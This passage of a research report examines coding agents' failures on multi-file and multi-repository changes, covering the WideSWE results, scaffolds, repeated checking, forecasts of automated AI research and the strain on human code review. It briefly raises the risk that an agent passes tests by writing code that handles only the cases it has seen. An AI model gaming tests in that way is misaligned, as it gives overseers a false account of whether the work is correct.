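Both ports divided the work among many agents, but splitting doesn't help with every change. On 89 WideSWE tasks, one joint run and a separate run for each repository had nearly equal totals, but one approach did better on bug fixes and the other on features.

| GPT-5.6-sol in Codex | One joint run | Separate runs |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes solved, of 29 | 10 (34.5%) | 13 (44.8%) |
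| Features solved, of 60 | 26 (43.3%) | 19 (31.7%) |
| All tasks solved, of 89 | 36 (40.4%) | 32 (36.0%) |
| Repositories where existing behaviour still passed its tests | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| Model calls per task | 95 | 297 |

Wang and colleagues suggest that a narrower task helps an agent focus on finding and fixing a defect, whereas a feature often requires implementing new behaviour across repositories together. The explanation is plausible, but the differences are only three bug fixes and seven features. Of the 20 tasks that only one method solved, the joint run solved 12 and the separate runs solved eight.

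Separate runs were best at recovering work the joint run had left out, completing 12 of the 20 repositories it hadn't touched. For example, they finished all three of Sentry's toolkits and repaired both libraries of web page components, whereas the joint run had done only one toolkit and one library.

Separate runs did worse when one repository held a fact that the other needed. In a task involving Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, the joint run used the code in one repository to make compatible changes in the other. The separate run guessed how the other repository worked and wrote code that didn't fit. In a Symfony task, two repositories had to implement the same behaviour. The joint run compared its two versions, noticed a difference and corrected it. The separate runs left errors in both.

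Mohammadi and colleagues found the same pattern in a more controlled setting. Delegating parts of a job to subagents (agents that another agent starts and directs) hurt performance on a tightly coupled task. It did no harm when the job was a set of independent fixes in 12 modules, with one test each and no shared names or imports. Each group in these trials had three to 12 attempts, and the researchers treat the results only as a sign of the effect's direction.

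They call the likely cause a handoff gap, which occurs when the agent in charge knows a fact that never reaches the agent that needs it. Suppose the shop's owner gives the database and the checkout to one agent and the monthly report to another. If the first agent decides that messages will contain cents and doesn't tell the second, the second may leave the report in dollars. Having one agent do everything in sequence avoids the gap but takes longer.

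Agents can also coordinate through a written agreement. In Bun's port, the porting guide and the record of memory lifetimes gave all 64 agents the same rules, and the old code showed how each file interacted with the others. The agents had access to much of what they needed to know about one another's work, while the separate WideSWE runs had only the original request and one repository.

This explanation would be easy to test on WideSWE. Before the separate runs began, an agent with access to every repository could write a page describing the names, formats and behaviour that the repositories must share. If success on features then rose to the level of the joint runs, the problem was a lack of agreement on these details. If it didn't, splitting the work must do harm in some other way.

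Splitting also uses more computing, because each separate run has to explore its repository, read the request and run tests. The extra calls didn't raise the total on WideSWE, so more computing doesn't help much by itself. Bun used its extra calls for reviews and repairs guided by compiler errors and failing tests.

### How much does the scaffold add?

The scaffold can matter a great deal on large changes, though the evidence comes from only a few comparisons. GPT-5.2 nearly doubled its score on SWE-Bench ProMax when it ran in OpenHands instead of mini-SWE-agent. On WideSWE, GPT-5.6-sol solved more tasks in OpenAI's own Codex than in Anthropic's Claude Code at the same reasoning setting.

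| GPT-5.6-sol on WideSWE | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks solved | 42.5% | 32.5% |
| Repositories where existing behaviour still passed its tests | 91.0% | 85.1% |
| Model calls per task | 87 | 135 |

The overall difference is 12 tasks out of 120. If the two scaffolds had different outcomes on about 22% of tasks, as joint and separate runs did, a gap this wide would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. That chance would be higher if their outcomes differed on more tasks, and Wang and colleagues don't report repeated runs that would show whether the gap is real.

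The agent made 55% more calls in Claude Code, so doing less work doesn't explain its lower score there. OpenAI may have trained the model to use Codex's tools and instructions, and unfamiliar ones may make its work less productive. If so, the result reflects how well the model and scaffold match, and doesn't show that Codex is the better scaffold for other models.

But scaffolds from a model's own developer don't always do better. GitHub tested its Copilot scaffold on TerminalBench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and found that it did as well as or better than the model developers' scaffolds. GitHub has a stake in this result, and it also found that scores vary from one run to the next. TerminalBench also doesn't focus on changes across many files.

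The large ports depended on a different kind of scaffold, which organises many agents. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows in Claude Code, each taking items from a list and sending them through writing, review and correction. Sumner says that without the workflow feature, the port would have required a custom-built scaffold.

Such a scaffold directly addresses two of the failures in WideSWE. An agent can forget the second repository, but a program that works through a list of 1,448 files won't skip one. The program also won't stop after the first set of tests passes if it is told to continue until no tests fail. Neither feature stops an agent from writing the wrong behaviour, the most common failure among the strongest agents on WideSWE, so agents also need a check that can detect that mistake.

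### Why repeated checks make such a difference

Bun's port didn't need to be right on the first attempt. This matters because small error rates compound over a large change, as the earlier formula $p^n$ shows. If each of the port's 1,448 files had a 98% chance of being right the first time, the chance of getting them all right would be less than one in a trillion.

Suppose a share $e$ of $n$ files contain an error after the first attempt. Each round of checks then finds and repairs a share $d$ of the remaining errors without adding new ones. If errors occur independently, the chance that every file is right after $k$ rounds is

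$$P = \left(1 - e(1-d)^k\right)^n$$

The table applies this to 1,448 files, assuming for illustration that 10% start with an error and that each round repairs 90% of the remaining errors.

| Rounds of checks and repairs | Files still wrong, on average | Chance that every file is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | Almost 0% |
| 1 | 14 | Almost 0% |
| 2 | 1.4 | 23% |
| 3 | 0.14 | 87% |

If each round repaired only half of the remaining errors, it would take ten rounds to do as well as three do here. That is slower and more expensive, but still feasible for a team with a large budget. An agent with one attempt and no access to the tests that decide whether its change is accepted can't correct its errors this way.

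More rounds don't fix errors that the checks can't detect. If the checks in this example always missed 1% of the original errors, one or two files would stay wrong however long the agents kept working. Bun's 19 regressions were errors of this kind. They remained even though two agents had reviewed every line of the port and the whole test suite had passed before Sumner merged it.

Experiments also show that outside feedback helps, by amounts that vary widely. On LongCLI-Bench, giving Claude Opus 4.6 test results between attempts more than tripled its success rate. BOBA-Bench, a benchmark from November 2026, found a smaller benefit. Agents completed 95% of single requests but only 51% in chains of 20, and one round of external correction and repair raised the rate in chains to 59%.

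When agents in BOBA-Bench had to decide whether code was correct, they were right 53% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Agents that can't recognise their own mistakes have little reason to fix them, which may be why they need correction from outside.

The reviewing agents in Bun's port caught serious errors, though at that level of accuracy they would have been almost useless. Their job was probably easier because they could compare each translated file with the Zig original and the porting guide instead of judging the code from scratch. Their misses also mattered less, because the compiler and the tests would catch many of them.

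Sumner gives examples of what the reviewers caught but no figures for how many errors they missed or how often they raised false alarms. Researchers could measure both by planting known errors in translated files and having agents review them, with the original file available in half the trials. If the agents did much better with the original, it would mean they can check a translation far more reliably than they can check new code.

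## What does this mean for forecasts of automated AI research?

Agents' weakness on multi-file changes probably delays automated AI research by months rather than many years. Forecasters have treated large codebases as a small obstacle. AI also already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic, even though the best agent on WideSWE failed more than half the tasks in September 2026. The delay could be much longer if agents keep writing code that does the wrong thing whenever they have no test to catch it. That problem affects small changes too, and forecasters disagree more about how long it will last.

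### Adding up the gaps

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI taking over the work of AI researchers within a few years. The forecast behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), is now mostly of historical interest, but it includes a separate delay for engineering on large codebases. It estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, much faster and more cheaply. By the full definition, the company could use 5% of its computing budget to run 30 agents for each of its research engineers, with each agent finishing tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The definition covers carrying out experiments but not choosing them.

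Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps method starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a program can score. They first predict when AI will saturate five of its seven tasks, meaning it scores about as well as the best human would in eight hours. Extrapolating past scores gave a date in 2026. They then list the ways real work at an AI company is harder than RE-Bench, estimate how many months AI will need to overcome each, and add up the months. These are months of progress at the 2024 rate, so they take less calendar time if AI speeds up research along the way.

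The table shows the median estimates in months. The last column combines the views of two forecasters from the company FutureSearch.

| Gap between RE-Bench and a superhuman coder | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon: projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity: large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops: no tests supplied and only a vague description | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
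| Parallel projects: several codebases that work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialization: the company's own projects | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

To cross the engineering-complexity gap, an AI has to complete a wide variety of AI research projects that require modifying more than 20,000 lines of code in files totaling more than 500,000 lines. It gets clear instructions and unit tests. It has to succeed 80% of the time on projects that would take a person about a month, and cost no more than the person would. The previous milestone has the same conditions, but its projects require modifying at most 10,000 lines in files totaling up to 20,000.

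Lifland guessed that doubling the modified lines and multiplying the surrounding code by 25 adds about as much difficulty as making the whole project four times as large. That is two doublings, which at about three months each would take six months. Lifland halved this to three months, reasoning that AI would adapt to larger projects faster if nothing else about the tasks got harder. Jurkovic accepted this reasoning, but the FutureSearch forecasters thought the pace was aggressive given how few data points there were. They added that an AI might have to understand a million lines of code to make the right changes, and that training it might require artificial projects of that size, which could be very hard to produce.

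Engineering complexity makes up less than a tenth of the total in Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast and about 15% in FutureSearch's. Most of the figures are judgments, and Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for time horizons and for cost and speed than for the other gaps.

Other assumptions mattered more. In May 2025, after feedback from Peter Johnson, Lifland changed how the model handles diminishing returns in software research. That change alone moved Lifland's median date eight months later, more than twice as long as the engineering-complexity gap. Together, the May changes moved the median from December 2028 to March 2030. Lifland replied that the forecasts had become "noticeably but not greatly" longer and still gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by 2027.

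### Which gap do multi-file failures belong to?

The changes that agents fail at today are far smaller than these milestones require. The median WideSWE change is 416 lines, about a fiftieth of what the engineering-complexity milestone requires. The port of Bun to Rust was much larger than that milestone requires. It was only one closely supervised project, and the milestone requires an 80% success rate across a wide variety of projects, but it suggests that size isn't the main obstacle when the feedback is good.

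WideSWE tasks are hard in two ways that the forecast lists separately. They involve several codebases that work together, which makes them parallel projects. The agent also can't run the tests that determine whether it has succeeded, which is closer to the feedback-loops gap.

Lifland expected parallel projects to take little more than a month, reasoning that an AI able to handle one huge codebase would already have most of the necessary skills. The WideSWE results partly support this, since GPT-5.6-sol did no better when it worked on each repository separately. Most of its failures were wrong behaviour in repositories it had edited, and better feedback would presumably have caught many of them.

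The engineering-complexity row alone doesn't cover the full effect of multi-file failures. Adding the rows for feedback loops and parallel projects gives about 10 months for Lifland, 7 for Jurkovic and 31 for FutureSearch. At twice the 2024 rate of AI progress, these would take about 5, 4 and 16 calendar months. These are upper estimates for multi-file changes, because vague instructions and missing tests also make small changes harder.

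### Extending the time horizon

A rival approach leaves out the separate gaps and extends a single trend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures each model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. It can be written as

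$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $b$ determines how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, that chance is 50%.

Forecasts based on the trend in how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it takes a person, don't need a separate delay for multi-file changes. If carrying a change into a second repository takes a person three more hours, the task counts as three hours longer, and models are expected to complete it a little later on the same trend. This works only if the extra hours are about as hard for an AI as other hours of human work, and if the trend is based on tasks that include such changes.

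There are reasons to doubt both. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that its tasks are self-contained and that people should be able to start them without already knowing the code. Lifland and Jurkovic found that the eight-hour tasks typically required changing about 250 lines in files that totalled 500 lines. METR also doesn't count easily divided work as one long task, so F Prime's repeated edit to 244 files would count as one short task done many times.

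An average can also hide a kind of work that a model never gets right. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's horizon could keep rising while the model still failed every time at changes across several repositories.

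Lifland's version allows for this by requiring a longer horizon. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about six working months on real projects, but ten working years on tasks like METR's. The main reasons were that real work gives poorer feedback and that METR's human testers weren't the best engineers and didn't know the code. This twentyfold adjustment includes the engineering gap, but it also covers much else. Lifland put more weight on the benchmarks-and-gaps model because it makes the gaps explicit.

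### What the latest time horizons imply

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's finding that, as of 20 November, time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

At that pace, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to a working month of 160 hours in about nine months, and to ten working years in almost three years. Lifland's twentyfold adjustment accounts for about 16 months of any such forecast. Lifland and Jurkovic also wanted 80% reliability rather than 50%. In METR's early data, the horizon at 80% was about five times shorter, which would add another eight months at the current pace.

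Faster growth would make these differences much smaller. In their original model, Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40% to 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only

$$\frac{4.5}{1 - 0.9} = 45 \text{ months}$$

so the horizon becomes infinite within four years, however short it was at the start. From the 15-minute starting point, a required horizon of ten years instead of one month would add only about nine months to the forecast. With constant doublings, it would add 31. An engineering gap that enters the forecast only as a longer required horizon would therefore hardly matter.

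Lifland and Jurkovic argue for accelerating growth because, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks, though they weren't sure this would hold for AI. Lifland's May 2025 revision lowered the probability of accelerating growth at short horizons and raised it at long ones.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons grow seems more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how METR estimates human working times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress at the current pace. Long tasks are especially a problem because, as of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only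 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

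A single new model can also make a forecast look wrong. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra called this much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because Claude Opus 4.6 had just reached about 12 hours. But METR's range for that model was 5 to 66 hours. The 27 hours reported in November is also close to the original prediction, though it comes from a different set of tasks.

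### Work without a checkable answer

Models do worse when a program can't score the result. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour horizon doesn't apply to those tasks.

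Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that AI capabilities had begun improving faster on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics. Answers to tasks in these fields are easy to check automatically, which makes it easier to train models on these tasks. Epoch AI warns that the speed-up may not extend to other work.

OpenAI reports that in October its agents completed 46% of the tasks its researchers delegated that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the task length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. Part of that gain may have come from researchers getting better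 at choosing what to delegate.

Naam (2026) draws a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those of the same models inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon is only about 12 minutes, and Naam argues that the gap is growing.

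An 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that no agent could complete, though. If 15% of the delegated tasks were impossible or badly described, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam's article discusses impossible tasks as one of the objections to its argument. Also, if the gap stayed constant at 33 times, it would amount to only about 18 months of progress at METR's pace. If the gap keeps growing, the delay will grow too.

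### How much can one slow kind of work hold back the rest?

Suppose agents make 80% of research work ten times faster and don't speed up the other 20% at all. A project that used to take 100 days now needs 8 days for the fast part and 20 for the slow part. The whole project takes 28 days, so it is about 3.6 times as fast as before. In general, if a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest stays the same,

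$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1 - f) + f/s}$$

Even infinitely fast agents could make this project only five times as fast. As agents speed up the rest of the work, the slow part grows from 20% of the working time to 71%.

Multi-file engineering belongs in the slow 20% only if agents save no time on it. An agent that often fails can still save time, as long as someone can tell when it has failed. Suppose the slow part consists entirely of multi-file engineering, and an engineer spends a tenth of the usual time checking each attempt, then does the work by hand if the agent got it wrong.

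| Agent's success rate on the slow part | How much faster that part becomes | How much faster the whole becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers don't use the agent | 1 | 3.6 |
| 42.5%, the best result on WideSWE | 1.5 | 4.7 |
| 70% | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 90% | 5 | 8.3 |

These figures depend on quick and accurate checking. If checking the agent's work took half as long as doing the task by hand, an agent with a 42.5% success rate would save no time.

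Little is known about how much of AI research consists of engineering that spans many files. Lifland and Jurkovic describe research that involves separate pipelines for training, experiments and data analysis. A change to a data format could affect all three. But researchers also write many short scripts and change settings for single experiments, and agents can do much of that without touching the shared code.

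OpenAI's results suggest that agents find some of the core engineering of AI research hard. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Inference code has to be fast as well as correct, so the failures may have nothing to do with the number of files.

Anthropic measures the share of its research that AI leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. Weighted by human working time, the share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. The Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude rate them. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Sorting the same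 tasks by the number of files and repositories they changed would show whether multi-file work makes up much of what Claude doesn't lead.

A laboratory could also build private benchmark tasks from pull requests its own researchers have merged, then compare agents' success on changes of different sizes. The tasks should include work that researchers chose not to delegate to agents, since leaving it out would make agents look better than they are.

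### Is AI research already faster?

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They estimate that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

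*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the main reservations. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the explanation, but the evidence doesn't come from a controlled experiment. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

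METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This would be strong evidence against a lasting obstacle if outsiders could examine the analysis of bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted it, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz also considers the possibility that progress jumped once with the model Claude Mythos and then continued at its old rate. The scores of public models alone fit that explanation, but the scores of later internal models don't.

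Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers' work must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. AI capabilities grow through more computing power and better algorithms. If each had contributed half of the growth, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for capabilities to grow twice as fast. Cotra allows for a factor of two to three.

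Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress on algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. New improvements also get harder to find, so Cotra's estimate for today is about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

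Cotra's estimate limits how much of the work can have stayed at its old speed. By the bottleneck formula, labour can be ten times as productive only if that share is at most a tenth. If the true figure is four times, the share could be as high as a quarter. So if Cotra's assumptions are roughly right, engineering that agents can't speed up at all is a fairly small part of Anthropic's research. But the assumptions are simple, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain.

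METR's assessment led many observers to expect automated research sooner. Mowshowitz puts the measured pace several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Mowshowitz adds that, by a naive extrapolation, full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, meaning AI would develop its successors without people. Cotra gets a similar date for superintelligence if the acceleration compounds. Both extrapolations start from METR's estimate, so they aren't independent evidence that research has sped up. According to Naam, recent updates from the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also project runaway AI progress fairly soon.

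### A lasting brake or a passing gap?

Work that a program can't easily score could slow the automation of AI research for a long time. Lifland raised this possibility in 2025, after repeatedly seeing progress on easily scored tasks outpace its practical effects. Companies can train models on tasks that a program can score, and agents improve by trying many approaches and keeping what works. But a change to a training pipeline may have no test that captures what the researcher wanted, and more attempts don't help if nobody can tell which one is right. A mistake may appear only after an expensive experiment gives a misleading result. As agents speed up other parts of research, these hard-to-score changes take up most of the remaining time.

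In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. The report warned that AI research has many potential bottlenecks, so overall progress probably wouldn't keep up with OpenAI's measures of agents' work.

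The gap may be temporary, because agents already complete enormous changes when they have good checks and enough computing power, and AI companies can supply both. OpenAI calculated that median agent use in October was worth $2,400 per researcher per day at list prices. At that rate, 69 researchers use as much in a day as the entire Bun port cost. Because errors compound, modest gains in accuracy can also greatly improve success on large changes. Agents went from struggling with SWE-Bench Pro to nearly solving it in about a year, though repairs to the benchmark's faulty tasks contributed. A company could also write more tests and reorganise its code to suit agents.

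The argument that the gap is temporary is stronger for changes where a reliable check already exists or is easy to write. It is weaker where writing the check is the hard part, because a larger budget allows more attempts but doesn't help identify the right one. Several measurements could show which situation better describes AI research.

| Measurement | Result that would favour a lasting brake | Result that would favour a passing gap |
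|---|---|---|
| Success on changes within one repository and across several, for successive models | The difference stays about the same | The difference shrinks with each generation |
| WideSWE with larger budgets and tests the agent can run | Most of the failures remain | Most of the failures disappear |
| OpenAI's agents on complex inference code | Success stays near 25% while other work improves | Success rises as fast as on other work |
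| Benchmark time horizons compared with horizons on internal research | The ratio keeps growing | The ratio stays level or falls |
| Pace of improvement at AI companies | It falls back towards the old rate | It stays at least twice as fast as more of the work becomes automatic |

The WideSWE experiment would be the easiest to run, because the tasks and tests already exist. Researchers should give the agent one set of tests and grade it on another, so that it can't pass by writing code that handles only the cases it has seen. They should also try the larger budget without the tests. If only the version with tests did much better, progress would depend on how quickly companies can write good checks for their own research code.

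## What does it mean for the people who review the changes?

Agents have given reviewers more code to read, and reading a change is a poor way to notice that an edit is missing from it. Reviewers report that changes are larger and more numerous, and that reviews are less thorough. The best available measurements show no sudden fall in quality, but they would miss many incomplete multi-file changes. The most promising safeguard is a test that runs the connected parts of a program together, because it can catch a missing edit even if nobody guessed which file needed it.

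### Why a missing edit is hard to see

A review tool shows a diff, a list of the lines that a change removes and adds in each file. A reviewer can check whether each of these lines is right, but the diff leaves out the files that the author didn't edit.

Suppose an agent converts the shop's prices to cents and submits the change for review. The diff covers the database model, the web interface, the checkout and the tests. Every edit is correct, and the tests pass. But the monthly report, which isn't in the diff, still treats the "price" values as dollars. To catch the mistake, the reviewer has to remember that the report exists, know that it reads the checkout's messages, and open it.

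The problem is worse when a change spans several repositories. A pull request normally covers one repository, so a change to three repositories arrives as three pull requests, often with different reviewers. When GPT-5.6-sol updated only the Go version of Sentry's toolkits, its Go code passed every test of the new behaviour. A reviewer of that code would have had good reason to approve it, and the people responsible for the Python and Ruby toolkits would have had no pull request to review.

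Reviewers also have to check that the edits in the diff agree with one another. Any two edited files might interact, and $n$ files form

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs. Ten files form 45 pairs and 20 files form 190, so doubling the number of files roughly quadruples the number of pairs. This is an upper limit on the pairs of edited files a reviewer might have to consider, and it is usually much too high. F Prime's 244 files form 29,646 pairs, but a reviewer can learn the repeated edit and look for exceptions.

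A missing edit involves a different kind of pair, between a file in the diff and a file outside it. A change to 10 files in a repository of 1,000 has 9,900 such pairs. Nobody checks them one by one, so catching a missing edit probably depends more on knowing the program than on reading the diff carefully.

Reviewers can compare the edited files thoroughly and still miss a mistake. In the task with Sentry's exception, the sender and the receiver matched, so the mistake shows only when someone compares the code with the original request.

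### What research on review says about size

Research from before coding agents gives reasons to worry about large changes. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* cites studies in which the size of a change helped predict defects (Nagappan and Ball, 2005; Kamei and colleagues, 2013) and larger changes took longer to review (Sadowski and colleagues, 2018). *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research as showing that a change's size, spread and presentation affect the reviewer's workload and the defects reviewers find.

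Careful review can work very well. Michael Fagan reported in 1976 that formal inspections found up to 80% of errors before testing began, according to *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026). But those inspections used trained moderators, meetings and checklists, and the team had to fix every recorded defect before moving on. Most developers now review code alone, on a screen, within hours to a day, so Fagan's figure is a poor guide to how many errors they will find in a modern pull request.

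None of this shows how often reviewers notice a missing edit. Large changes contain more defects, so reviewers can find more defects in them while catching a smaller share. To measure that share, researchers could take correct multi-file changes and, in each, either remove one necessary edit or make it wrong. Reviewers would then look for the fault in changes of different sizes. If they caught far fewer of the removed edits than the wrong ones, better tools for reading diffs would do little to help.

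### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The company reached that goal in April 2026.

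| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with a review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share without any human review rose from 11% to 32%. Because the total had also tripled, the number without human review grew roughly ninefold.

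Quality didn't visibly suffer. Reverts (pull requests that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of the total than before. But developers revert a change only if they notice a problem, and they would rarely revert one that was just incomplete. If the shop's owner found the monthly report wrong, the developers would add the missing edit instead of moving the whole shop back to dollars.

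He and colleagues therefore also looked for follow-up fixes. For each pull request merged after June 2025, they checked whether its author opened a bug fix in the same repository within 7 or 14 days. They compared AI-written pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Busy developers open more pull requests of every kind, so the researchers also counted pull requests for new features in the same period, a number that defects in the earlier code shouldn't affect.

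After AI-written pull requests, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a fix within seven days, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a feature. The researchers estimate the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points after seven days and 0.6 after 14, and neither difference is statistically significant. The p-value they report for seven days implies a margin of error of about two points either way, so the data are compatible with about two extra fixes per 100 AI-written pull requests, or with none.

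This test would probably miss the shop's mistake. The report runs at the end of the month, which may be more than 14 days after the merge. The person who fixes the mistake may not be the author of the checkout's new code, and the report may be in another repository. The researchers, who call their result suggestive, also had no data on which files each pull request changed, so they couldn't tell whether a fix was related to the earlier code.

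The comparison could also miss a drop in quality across all code. If thinner review let more defects through in both AI-written and other pull requests, the difference between them could stay at zero. Bug fixes per developer did grow faster than pull requests overall (2.6-fold against 1.8-fold), but the data don't show whether these fixes repaired old defects or new ones.

Reviewers had more pull requests to read during the study, and longer ones, but the number of files per pull request hardly changed. The study is therefore good evidence about the volume of review but weak evidence about changes to ten or more files.

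### Who does the reviewing?

Public projects, by contrast, seem to have become less willing to merge agents' work unchecked. In a sample from GitHub, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, which is the usual rate for human-written ones.

But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as a reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author. For catching missing edits, the developer is closer to an author, because someone who forgot to mention the monthly report in the request is likely to forget it again when reading the diff.

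### What reviewers report

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. The table shows how often respondents had certain problems, and how many thought each had become more or less common since people began writing code with AI.

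| Problem | At least half the time | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

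Descriptions of changes have improved, presumably because AI writes them. But authors seem to understand their changes less well than they used to, and for a multi-file change that matters more than the description. A reviewer who doesn't know what else reads the checkout's messages would normally ask the author, but an author who never read the code can't answer.

Two cases from the interviews involve dependencies. In one, an AI-written fix solved its intended problem but would have broken mail viewing in nearly every case, which the team noticed only after merging it. Another team had several open pull requests that depended on one another, so nobody could know what merging any one of them would do.

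These answers are recollections, and only 9% of the people invited took part. Developers who struggle with reviews may have been more likely to respond. Still, far more respondents thought changes had become too large than thought the opposite. Measurements by He and colleagues also show longer changes and less commenting.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries, found that reviewers didn't reject pull requests just because AI had written them. They wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would look after the code once it was merged. The survey suggests that these would make agents' work easier to review. Without them, the reviewer has to do the author's work, which Rahman and colleagues call reviewability debt.

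Reviewers of multi-file changes would benefit from a record of the places the agent inspected but decided not to edit, with its reasons. The scaffold could compile this record from the trajectory. When an agent concluded that Swagger's library already handled lists correctly, the record would have given the reviewer that specific claim to check. It would not have helped with the shop's monthly report if the agent had never opened that report.

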